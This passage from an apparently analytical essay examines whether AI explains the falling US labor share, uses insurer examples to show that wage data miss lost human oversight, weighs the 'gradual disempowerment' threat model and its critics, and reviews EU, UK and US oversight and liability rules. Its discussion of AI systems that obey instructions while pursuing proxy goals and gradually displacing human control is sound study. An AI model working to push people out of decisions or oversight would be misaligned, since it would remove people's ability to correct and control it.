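AI cannot have caused most of the decline since 2000. On the scale used above, the BLS share was about 56.4% in 2017, so more than two thirds of the fall had happened five years before ChatGPT. *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (Jayakumar, 2026) quotes research by Karabarbounis that found the share in 2022 was already the lowest since the Great Depression. In the Commerce Department's series, the share dropped by 1.3 points between 2021 and 2022 and by only 0.8 points over the next three years.

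Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks AI has contributed little to recent productivity gains either. In *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026), he attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring after the pandemic, and capital spending. He thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated profits in fewer firms. That would itself lower the labor share, because the firms that grow pay out little of their income in wages. Daco sees no reason why the labor share should stop falling at 50%.

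Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, offers some support. Total factor productivity grew by 1.5% in 2024 and only 0.8% in 2025. Companies' heavy spending on AI gave each worker more capital but hadn't yet made production noticeably more efficient.

Executives' forecasts suggest a modest effect. Yotzov and colleagues' respondents predicted that AI would cut employment by 0.7% and raise output by 0.8% over three years. If pay per worker and prices stayed the same, those changes would lower a labor share of 52.9% to about 52.1%. The actual share fell by more than that in two quarters of 2026. Either the executives are badly underestimating AI, which is possible given how fast it is improving, or something else caused most of the fall.

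Some evidence suggests that AI is contributing to the fall. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, credits AI adoption with part of the rise in productivity. Prakken finds no effect so far but gives a good reason to expect one. AI agents can do almost everything that workers in some occupations do, which makes σ unusually high for those jobs, and the price of using AI is falling quickly. By the formula above, a high σ and a falling price should together lower the labor share. The labor share also fell faster in 2026, while more firms were adopting AI and using agents, although tariffs, oil prices and interest rates were changing too.

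Job advertisements give a more direct sign that AI is changing what employers want from people. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) scores advertisements across the United States by how far generative AI could affect the work they describe. The average score has fallen, mostly in the occupations that started with the highest scores, where it fell for both junior and senior jobs. Employers seem to be asking people to do less of what AI can do. But employers may still pay workers as much for the rest of the job, so this is evidence about tasks rather than the labor share.

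A better test would compare the labor share in industries that use AI heavily with the share in those that hardly use it. Audoly's remark that the share is falling in all industries suggests causes that affect them all, but it doesn't show whether the share is falling faster where AI is common. The third-quarter productivity figures hint slightly that it might be. In manufacturing, productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3% and labor cost per unit of output rose 2.7%, while across all nonfarm businesses that cost fell. One would expect this if AI were mainly saving labor in offices. But these figures cover only one quarter, and manufacturers differ from other firms in many ways besides AI use.

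AI has therefore probably had little to do with the overall decline since 2000, but it may have contributed to the decline in 2026. An adjusted series through the end of the year, split by industry, would be far more informative than another record low.

### Two insurers and their wage bills

Even if AI had caused the entire fall, the labor share wouldn't show how many decisions firms had handed over to it. Suppose two insurers each produce $100 million of output a year and pay their staff $55 million. People decide or approve every claim at both.

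The first insurer employs ten handlers, who approve the AI's decisions on 200,000 claims a year. Each handler costs $60,000 a year, or $30 an hour for 2,000 hours. The insurer drops all approvals and moves the handlers to its sales team, so its wage bill doesn't change. Laying them off instead would have saved $600,000 a year.

The second insurer keeps a person in charge of every claim but automates typing, bookkeeping and the post room. It needs 200 fewer clerks, also at $60,000 each, so its wage bill falls by $12 million. The table excludes the cost of the software and any change in output.

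| What the insurer does | Labor share afterwards | Claims a person decides or approves |
|---|---|---|
| Drops approvals, moves handlers to sales | 55% | None |
| Drops approvals, lays handlers off | 54.4% | None |
| Automates clerical work, keeps handlers | 43% | All |

The first insurer has removed people from 200,000 decisions a year, which lowers its labor share by at most 0.6 points. Someone who saw only the wage bills would worry instead about the second insurer, where a person still decides claims. Human approvals can disappear from the economy with little effect on the labor share because they take so little paid time, $3 worth per claim in this example.

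The labor share also doesn't show whether human oversight is effective or only nominal. The salaries of Cigna's doctors counted as labor income no matter how little time they spent on each refusal. The income that workers lose goes to shareholders, lenders, landlords and governments, who are people or answer to people, rather than to machines. An owner who personally sets the rules for an insurer's AI may control its decisions closely but receive only profit for it, which isn't labor income.

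Employees' share of income can be low for reasons other than firms needing fewer people. In 1929, when no firm could have run its business without people, the share was 49.5%, almost exactly what the Commerce Department reports now. Many more Americans then worked for themselves, on farms and in small shops, so their earnings didn't count as employees' pay.

The labor share measures how much production depends on paying people. If firms pay workers exactly what they add to output, it also shows how much output would fall if everyone worked 1% less. By BLS figures, that was 0.64% in 2000 and is about 0.53% now. Firms with market power pay workers less than they add, so the true loss would be somewhat larger. It would also be much larger if a whole group stopped work at once. Air traffic controllers' pay is a tiny part of the price of a ticket, but flights stop without them. So if governments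 and firms heed people because they need their labor, people's influence may depend more on what would stop without them than on their share of income.

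## Could decisions made firm by firm disempower people in general?

Governments and companies need people's work, which gives people some influence over them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues argue that AI could end that need and much of the influence with it, even if no AI ever seizes power or disobeys an instruction. *Position* (2025), a version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, attributes this loss mainly to machines outcompeting people in almost every social function, including companionship.

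The argument, which 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* summarises for people choosing careers, has roughly five steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because they depend on human labor and thinking.
2. AI will become a better or cheaper choice than a person in nearly every role, including management and government.
3. Competition rewards those who replace people, so firms and states that hold back lose ground.
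4. Institutions that rely less on people serve them less well, and when one drifts away from human interests it pulls others along, as when rich companies influence a government.
5. People may eventually lose the means to reverse this.

In 80,000 Hours' account, the first firms and politicians to rely on AI benefit, so others copy them. Later, when a company's board overrules its AI, the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. The AI follows instructions throughout, but it pursues measures of success, such as revenue or attention, that only roughly match what is good for people.

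Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes two phases in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. In the first, people must align AI, or get it to do what they intend. In the second, they must keep effective control of the future alongside AI that outperforms them at essentially everything. Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on the second phase.

### An economy that needs people less

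People now influence the economy as workers and as customers. Firms pay wages, workers spend them, and other firms compete to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI takes over the work.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, explained the economic part of the argument to Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025. He accepts in principle economists' point that people who are worse than machines at everything can still find work at whatever they are least bad at, but he thinks people will be too slow and unreliable to involve. Suppose a person adds $12 an hour to an automated process, but the process loses $15 an hour waiting for that person and guarding against mistakes. The firm would not hire them even for free. Investors would then get better returns from machines than from universities and training, so people would fall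 further behind.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share that people control falls from all of it to 5%. People are five times richer but have little say in what the economy does, which is relative disempowerment. If AI-run firms have meanwhile bid up the price of land tenfold, people can afford only half as much land as before. Absolute disempowerment begins when they can no longer afford what they need. Duvenaud expects a long and comfortable period before land, energy or some other basic resource becomes scarce enough to cause this. He estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100, but admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small rent forever.

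To detect such a change early, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring three things in addition to the labor share: what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. The first is close to the figure that no economy-wide survey yet collects.

The proposed remedies include rules that require human oversight, progressive taxes on revenue from AI, stronger democratic processes, and AI delegates that represent people's interests while remaining competitive. These would not all protect the same thing. A tax can replace lost wages without giving anyone a say in a decision. An oversight rule can give a few people that say, but it may replace hardly any wages.

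### Where a firm's choice enters

Firms' choices come in at the third step, where competition rewards replacing people with AI. An insurer that considers replacing its claims handlers asks whether AI would do the work better or more cheaply. It has no reason to ask how the change affects people's influence in general, because its own effect on that influence is tiny.

Suppose a country has 1,000 insurers with ten claims handlers each. Together, those 10,000 people could refuse to apply an unjust rule, or tell a newspaper about it. If one insurer replaces its ten handlers, the total falls by only 0.1%, which nobody would notice. If every insurer does the same, no handlers are left to refuse. This is an externality, like the lost sales in Falk and Tsoukalas' model, except that people lose leverage instead of firms losing customers.

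Whether people in general lose power also depends on decisions made outside firms. Legislatures decide whether an AI can own property and who pays tax, and voters have some influence over those decisions. Even if every insurer automated everything, people would lose control of their governments only if governments also stopped answering to them.

Firms could disempower people without removing them from decisions altogether. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI chatbots, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams might win because they are faster, even if their work reflects human values less well. Important work could then drift away from what people want, even with a person on every team.

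### What head office learns from the branch

In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan". The store managers kept their jobs but lost much of their authority. By contrast, a founder who stops drawing a salary but keeps most of the shares loses wages but not authority. People can lose either one without the other, so a count of jobs can miss a loss of authority entirely.

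The Mrs. Fields case comes from *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume. In his 1945 case against central planning, Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is local, such as which lorry is travelling half empty, and that no planner could gather it in time, so someone on the spot had to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument because it can record and learn what only the local manager used to know, and can process far more information at the centre.

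Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafes. Contracts cannot cover everything, so how hard each manager works at learning the neighborhood's tastes depends partly on what the manager could earn if negotiations with headquarters broke down. A manager who owns the cafe has something to fall back on. But headquarters can coordinate the cafes if it owns them both. Let λ be the number of times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes under this coordination, and α the fraction of its value that the manager could realise alone. The model's bargaining rule gives a weight of 1/6 to what a manager and headquarters can do as a pair and 1/2 to what the manager can do alone. The manager's incentive from these two sources is proportional to

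central ownership: λ/6

local ownership: 1/6 + α/2

Headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive when it owns the cafes, so central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could realise 20% of the value alone, coordination would have to make effort at least 60% more productive to guarantee this.

That result assumes headquarters can obtain what the manager knows. If it cannot, a cafe is useless to headquarters without its manager, the gain from coordination disappears, and local ownership is always better. AI moves a firm from the second case to the first by making the manager's knowledge transferable.

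Headquarters must also be able to handle the information. If there are N branches and it can process only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 20 branches, α still 20% and a λ of 1.5, the condition fails if headquarters can process five branches, because λ would have to exceed 4.9. It holds once headquarters can process 17. Better AI could therefore move authority to the top even if the branches and their managers did not change.

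As evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, after which managers at headquarters rather than in the stores decided what each store would stock. They also report that the four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and that firms which invest more in information technology tend to grow larger. But the retail cases predate modern AI, and a rise in the largest chains' market share doesn't show that store managers lost authority within them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to test whether firms that adopt AI centralise authority. They also expect some decisions to stay local because the response must be very fast, the case is rare, the law requires a licensed professional, or people want a human to decide.

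Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that large companies can lobby more effectively, and that those that run AI search and summary systems also influence what the public reads. They cite research finding that US policy already follows the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens.

Their model treats headquarters as a single party, so it does not show who decides there. They cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning processes as few as 60 bits of information a second, and a chief executive thinks no faster than a store manager. Most of headquarters' extra capacity to process information therefore comes from the AI. A few executives could gain formal authority over thousands of decisions while the AI gained real authority over most of them.

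### A few people in control, or nobody?

Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to seize power, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. He argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI does earn wages, competition among cheaply copied AI systems could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

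The tax need not be enormous. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $53, roughly their current share in the United States. AI then takes over all the work and doubles output to $200. A 26.5% tax on all income would give the former workers their $53 back. If output rose fivefold, the rate would be 10.6%.

Davidson also thinks owners would keep control of culture, because they would pay for most of it, and that the leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power. He sees no reason for a few dozen such people to compete so hard that they all lose power. He guesses that a future in which everyone is disempowered despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing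 to hand decisions to aligned AI could itself be a grave mistake.

The best reply to the tax calculation is that taxes would restore people's income but not their leverage. A worker can threaten to stop working, but someone who lives on a government payment has nothing comparable to withhold. Property rights also depend on the state, so they would be less secure if the state no longer needed property owners. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Duvenaud expects many citizens to become full-time activists, because the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to give their group more.

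Duvenaud also offers two historical examples of owners who lost control. The English aristocracy had land and political connections but largely missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and kings with absolute power became figureheads. These examples show that ownership is a weaker protection than it seems. But the new wealth went to other people, and Charles I lost his power and was executed after a civil war. Both examples fit a transfer of power between groups of people better than a quiet transfer to machines.

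Davidson's point about AI advisers depends on whom the AI works for. An insurer's AI might pursue the company's targets without serving the interests of the chief executive, who can be dismissed for missing them, or the shareholders, who rarely know what the company is doing. Leaders of large organisations already spend much of their time meeting the organisation's demands. But most of them also want to keep their positions, and they would have to ignore much advice to give up all control by accident. On present evidence, Davidson is probably right that power concentrated in a few people is the more likely outcome.

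Whether a few people hold power or nobody does might make little difference to a dismissed claims handler who owns no shares, but the two outcomes call for different responses. If a few people hold power, others can try to vote them out, sue them or break up their companies. If nobody holds power, a new chief executive or prime minister faces the same competition as the last one and makes the same choices. A measure of human control can hide this distinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates people's effective influence from 0 to 1, but a world run by ten people could score well because, as the paper acknowledges, the rating leaves open how that influence is distributed.

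### Can people take the decisions back?

Shareholders can delegate decisions to managers, and voters to officials, without giving up their power, because they can replace the people they delegate to. By the same reasoning, a firm that delegates decisions to an AI keeps its power if it can switch the AI off. Davidson adds that gradual disempowerment, unlike a sudden coup, would give people time to see the problem and use AI to help solve it.

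Firms sometimes take decisions back from AI, as Klarna partly did when it began recruiting customer service staff again. But Klarna could find them because many other companies still employed people in that role.

The ability to revoke can decay while the right to do so stays the same. Suppose an insurer's AI saves it $2 million a year, but changes in the market lead the AI to make mistakes that cost $3 million a year. Going back to human handlers would gain the insurer $1 million a year. If the handlers still work there, the change costs $500,000 and pays for itself in six months. Five years later, the insurer has to recruit and train new handlers and rebuild its procedures for $10 million, which takes ten years to recover. If rivals now settle claims in a minute and slower service would lose the insurer $1.5 million a year in customers, going back never pays. The board could lawfully order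 the change on any day of those five years. (The figures are invented.)

Buying a different AI instead may well be the sensible choice for the insurer, but it would not put people back in charge. The board also has to notice that something is wrong, which becomes harder as staff lose skills and checking gets more expensive. In the scenario from 80,000 Hours, officials find that they do not understand the AI behind key services well enough to change what it does.

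The loss of human expertise is worse when many firms delegate at once. An insurer that dismisses its claims handlers can later hire from its competitors, but if they have all dismissed theirs too, there is nobody experienced to hire. Each insurer that keeps no handlers therefore makes it harder for the others to go back, and has no reason to take that into account. As a result, delegation can be very hard for an industry to reverse even when any single firm could reverse it alone.

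Delegating decisions to AI can be hard to revoke without being permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost effective influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. An industry that needs five expensive years to retrain people still has such a means. It might lose it if nobody could afford the retraining, or if the AI also ran the courts, schools and government departments that would have to organise the change.

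### Pushback, and the record of past machines

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that disempowerment scenarios leave out most of what people do when they feel threatened. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it. He expects protest movements and counter-movements, countries that adopt AI at very different speeds, and people who resist because they feel their freedom is at risk. Expectations can also change events, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of advanced AI could produce what he calls a social singularity, a sudden break in how society behaves, before the technology arrives.

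There are small examples of such pushback. Meta scaled back its keystroke recording after employees petitioned, and Klarna responded to complaints about quality. But Meta wanted data that only its staff could supply, and Klarna wanted to keep its customers. Both cases suggest that pushback works when a company needs the people who object, and according to the argument, AI will reduce that need.

Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight and then abandon it under competitive pressure. He also thinks that if 30% or 40% of people had no work, a government could not tolerate protest on the scale they could organise, and would restrict their freedoms. This is speculation, and it partly supports Jedlička's point, because a government that has to suppress a third of its population is in a major conflict, which it might lose.

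Past automation is another reason to doubt that these decisions would disempower people. 80,000 Hours grants that technology has helped people live longer and more comfortable lives, and ITIF, the think tank that opposed higher taxes on machinery, expects investment in machines to raise wages. But in the past, new technology also created tasks that people did better than machines, so the record doesn't show what happens when AI does the new tasks too. People could also become better off without having control over decisions, as when the staff of a centrally run cookie shop are better paid but have no say in the baking.

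### Which steps have evidence behind them?

Some historical evidence supports the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Duvenaud says that states which educated their citizens and gave them political rights built stronger armies and economies. Kulveit and colleagues also point to rentier states, whose governments live largely on income from oil or other resources. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and often give them fewer rights. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions can survive a fall in the government's need for taxpayers. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. Needing people is probably one of several reasons governments treat them well.

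The claim that AI will outperform people in nearly every role is a forecast, though each year of progress makes it more plausible. AI already does many office tasks better than the average person. The forecast is weaker for work that depends on touch, presence or trust, and 80,000 Hours does not say when AI would take over other work.

Better evidence supports the claim that competition rewards firms for replacing people, at least for single tasks. Firms automate when it saves them money, even when the economy gains little. But researchers have not yet shown that competition makes firms automate more than they otherwise would, or that firms in general are quickly dropping human review.

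The later steps are mostly conjecture. Money influences governments, so an economy that drifted from human interests could plausibly cause the state to do the same, but nobody has measured how strong this effect is. The effect of AI-made media on what people want is even less certain. Studies have found that some people lose skills or fail to gain them when they use AI, but this is far from showing that a society could not recover from disempowerment.

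The conclusion depends on all five steps being true. If each has an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the conclusion has a 33% chance. Duvenaud puts the chance of disaster at 70–80%. To reach that figure by this route alone, each step would need an average chance of about 93–96%. His figure may include other routes, but the evidence does not justify that much confidence in all five steps. A serious loss of influence by most people requires fewer steps than a permanent loss by everyone, so it is more likely.

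### Three years or thirty

The speed of replacement depends partly on how well people and AI work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that can employ people, machines or both. If a mixture works better than either alone, firms reduce the human share gradually as AI improves. If mixing works badly, firms are either all human or all machine, and the all-human firms can disappear abruptly once machines become cheaper. Handoffs between people and AI make mixing less efficient, which makes abrupt replacement more likely.

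Suppose AI replaced everyone in an industry where careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread. If the replacement took thirty years, three quarters of the workers would retire in that time, and firms would lay off only a quarter. If it took three years, only 7.5% would retire, and firms would have to lay off the rest. The three-year replacement would therefore provoke far more resistance, and Jedlička's objection is strongest in that case.

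A fast replacement would also leave very little time for correction. If it took three years, it would span at most one US presidential election, compared with seven or eight if it took thirty. A legislature that needed four years to agree on a tax or an oversight rule would finish after the industry had changed, and whoever owned the AI at the start would collect most of the gains. So a fast replacement makes concentration of power more likely. But it makes a permanent loss somewhat less likely, because nearly everyone who used to do the work would still be alive and able to resume it, unless the new owners had used the intervening time to make themselves impossible to remove.

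If the change took thirty years, Davidson's hope that people will notice and respond would be much more reasonable, since researchers could measure the effects and governments could try several remedies. But people would lose more of their ability to take decisions back. Most of those who had ever settled a claim without AI would have retired, and their successors might see no reason to learn how. Resistance would also be weaker, because few people protest when firms stop hiring for a job.

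An economy can also change slowly overall while each of its industries switches quickly. If mixed teams work badly, each industry may change little for years and then switch within two or three years, at a different time from other industries. National figures would show human work declining slowly and steadily over thirty years, even though people in any one industry had three years or less to object.

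## What could keep human oversight effective?

An insurer keeps a human check as long as the check saves the insurer more than it costs, or something stops the insurer from dropping it. In the earlier example, at a 2% error rate, a review saves the insurer $2 and costs $3, although it is worth $10 to society. Better tools could make the insurer keep the check by cutting the cost of a review below $2. Better working conditions could have the same effect by raising the share of errors that handlers catch from 50% to more than 75%. A court could raise what each error costs the insurer from $200 to more than $300. A legislature could also forbid the insurer to drop the check.

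Governments have mostly chosen to forbid firms from removing the human, which leaves the firms' incentives unchanged. If the law requires an insurer to have a person approve each claim, but careful approval loses money, the insurer will look for the cheapest approval the law accepts. A claims handler who clicks "approve" after two seconds costs it less than two cents. The automation tax that Falk and Tsoukalas propose has a similar weakness, because it would make replacing the handler more expensive without giving the handler more reason to read the file.

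### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or score borrowers. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware that people tend to rely on machines too much, override the output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

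Firms that use a high-risk system have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, stop using it if they have reason to think it endangers people, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

These duties come close to describing effective oversight, but they concern what overseers are able to do, and neither article sets a share of errors that overseers must catch. The articles also don't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a firm can often comply with someone on the loop. The exception is AI that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police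 and border authorities.

Some firms already seem to treat the oversight duty as paperwork. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams assume an organisational chart is enough to prove oversight.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, which FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) dates to July 8, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards. A firm that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law, but the bodies writing the standards missed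 deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note it has since updated.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay does not fix that. The delay also postpones any evidence about whether Article 14 makes overseers catch more errors.

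The insurer with the burst pipe would be exempt from these duties even after 2027, because the only insurance AI on the high-risk list is AI that assesses risks or sets prices for life and health policies. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, lists AI that manages health insurance claims as not high-risk, so a European insurer that refused claims the way Cigna did would probably be exempt too. The rules are stricter for public benefits, where AI that flags suspicious applications for sickness benefit is high-risk even if a case handler then investigates and decides.

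Software that summarises medical reports for a case handler is exempt because the handler must still review the relevant information in the reports. If handlers gradually stop opening the reports, that reason no longer holds, even though the software is the same.

### The right to reach a person

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already applies to firms in any industry. Its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A refusal to pay an insurance claim could well qualify. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes the very similar original British version as largely a prohibition. Firms could rely on a few exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. According to LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, people subject to such decisions have the right to obtain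 human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

Breaking Article 22 can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links it to an €825 million fine on Uber. But even a brief human review may exempt a decision from Article 22, which weakens the rule. LOTI and Shoosmiths insist that the review must be more than a token gesture, but this is harder to prove than whether a review took place.

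Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. The new rules, in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, took full effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British insurer can now generally let AI refuse a claim without human review, as long as it informs the claimant and lets them comment, reach a person and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

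The new law puts the human check at the appeal, where reviewers may well do the most good for the money. Suppose an insurer handles 200,000 claims a year and its AI wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 4,000. If handlers review every claim and catch half of the errors, they correct 2,000 at a cost of $600,000. Suppose instead that handlers review only appeals, at $15 each, and correct 80% of the errors among them. If 30% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 1,800 people whose claims the AI rightly refused, handlers correct 960 errors for $45,000. Each correction then costs the insurer about $47 instead of $300, but 3,040 people don't get the money they are owed, instead of 2,000. Those who never appeal are likely to include people who find it hard to write to an insurer.

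The British law also closes part of the loophole, because it treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". A doctor's 1.2-second signature should therefore not exempt a decision. However, ministers can pass regulations defining "meaningful". The data-protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance in March 2026. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) includes the example of an insurer that bases premiums on scores derived from drivers' social media posts. In November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

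Employers seem confused about whether their recruitment decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO concluded many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* adds that many called their tools "decision-support", though often no person was meaningfully involved. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is, but surveys that ask firms whether people make the final decision may get honest but wrong answers.

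In the United States, the rules vary by state. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software refuse care as medically unnecessary. A licensed professional must decide after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances. A doctor who signs without opening the file would break this rule, because it requires more than a signature. California's privacy agency also adopted rules in 2025 on automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare, and gave businesses until January 2027 to comply. Under these rules, human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

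### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that these policies assume people are able to do this, which nobody had tested. In passages that Wilson and colleagues quote, he also argues that the policies do harm because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms" and let agencies avoid responsibility for the results. Because a person will check the output, an agency may buy a poor algorithm it might otherwise have rejected, then blame that person when the algorithm fails.

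Green would put the burden on the institution instead of the individual reviewer. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and approve or reject it.

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that the better laws require more than a person's presence. Article 26 requires competence, authority and support, and California's rules require analysis. A duty also gives people who have been harmed someone to complain to, which matters even if reviewers do not improve average accuracy. If legislatures repealed these duties before replacing them, firms would have only their own incentives to check decisions, and those are too weak when much of the harm falls on others.

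These are reasons to keep an oversight duty, but they do not answer Green's main point. The fact-checking and radiology experiments showed that reviewers can make an AI's decisions worse, even when the reviewer is a competent, well-trained radiologist with full authority. Article 14 also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but someone can be aware of a bias and still have it.

Public approval of each algorithm would be impractical for private insurers, but Green's demand for evidence would apply well to them. A regulator could secretly add 200 files with known errors to an insurer's queue and count how many its handlers corrected. If they corrected half, the regulator could be 95% confident that the true share was between about 43% and 57%. It would need a second set of files, with correct decisions, to measure how often handlers wrongly change them. An insurer that failed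 the test could improve its reviews or stop telling customers that a person checks their claims.

### Making the firm pay for harm to others

If the law made the insurer compensate outsiders, its loss from each wrongful refusal would rise from $200 to as much as $1,000, since the earlier example put their harm at $800. At a 2% error rate, a review would then save the insurer $10 and it would gladly pay $3. In practice, only a fraction θ of outsiders would obtain compensation, so the insurer's average loss would be

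L = 200 + 800θ

The insurer would keep the check if θ were at least this high:

| AI error rate | Loss per error at which a review pays | Share of outsiders' harm the insurer must compensate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $300 | 12.5% |
| 1% | $600 | 50% |
| 0.6% | $1,000 | 100% |

So even patchy compensation can preserve a check when errors are fairly common, but it has to become more complete as the AI improves.

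Liability also gives the insurer a reason to review claims more carefully. Suppose a more careful review costs $5 instead of $3 and catches 80% of errors instead of half. At a 2% error rate without liability, the careful review saves the insurer only $3.20 and the ordinary one $2, so it would choose neither. With full liability, the careful review saves $16 and the ordinary one $10, so the insurer does best by paying for the careful one. It could also reduce its liability by buying more accurate AI, which would help claimants just as much.

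The reasoning is sound, but several things can keep θ low. A neighbour with an $800 claim for a damp ceiling may decide that hiring a lawyer isn't worth it. People may also be unable to prove that the AI's mistake caused their loss, especially if the insurer bought the model from one company and the data from another. Bauer points out that if customers can prove fault only one time in four, a firm would have to promise four times the loss to compensate them fully on average. Courts in common-law countries may strike down such a promise as a penalty, so Bauer suggests that firms there make faults easier to prove by keeping better logs and audit trails. The logs that Article 26 requires could help, but if a claimant learns of a mistake after seven months, the firm may already have deleted them.

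Bauer focuses on how a firm's promise to pay for uncorrected AI failures can reveal whether its staff are still able to correct them. Suppose an AI fails in 5% of cases and each uncorrected failure costs a client $1,000. A firm whose staff correct 80% of these failures would pay an average of $10 per case handled. A firm whose staff have lost the skill and correct only 20% would pay $40. If only the first firm can afford the promise, clients could use it to tell which firm still has capable staff. In Bauer's illustrative figures for five occupations, this works for software development and auditing in Britain but for none of them in the United States. The legal details therefore matter a great deal, though these figures come from a model and not from observed contracts.

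Liability gives firms the weakest incentive to keep human review when harm is rare and enormous. Suppose one decision in 100,000 causes $500 million of harm, and a $300 review would catch half of these errors. The review would prevent an average of $2,500 of harm per decision. But a firm with $10 million can't lose more than that, so the review is worth at most $50 per decision to the firm, which would skip it and risk bankruptcy.

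A government could require such firms to carry liability insurance, so that victims receive compensation even if the firm fails. But if careful and careless firms pay the same premium, insurance removes their reason to check for errors, because the insurer pays for them. The insurer would need to test each firm's reviewers and charge less if they did well. It would have little evidence for pricing a disaster that has never happened, and it could go bankrupt too.

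A liability rule can also encourage token oversight. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, withdrawn in 2025, excluded systems in which a person played a role, so a company could have reduced its exposure by describing its system as having a human in the loop. The ICO's approach to data protection is better. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that firms remain responsible for protecting personal data even when AI acts autonomously. If a firm is equally liable whether or not a person signs off, it can't reduce its liability by adding a token sign-off.

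### Giving reviewers a job they can do

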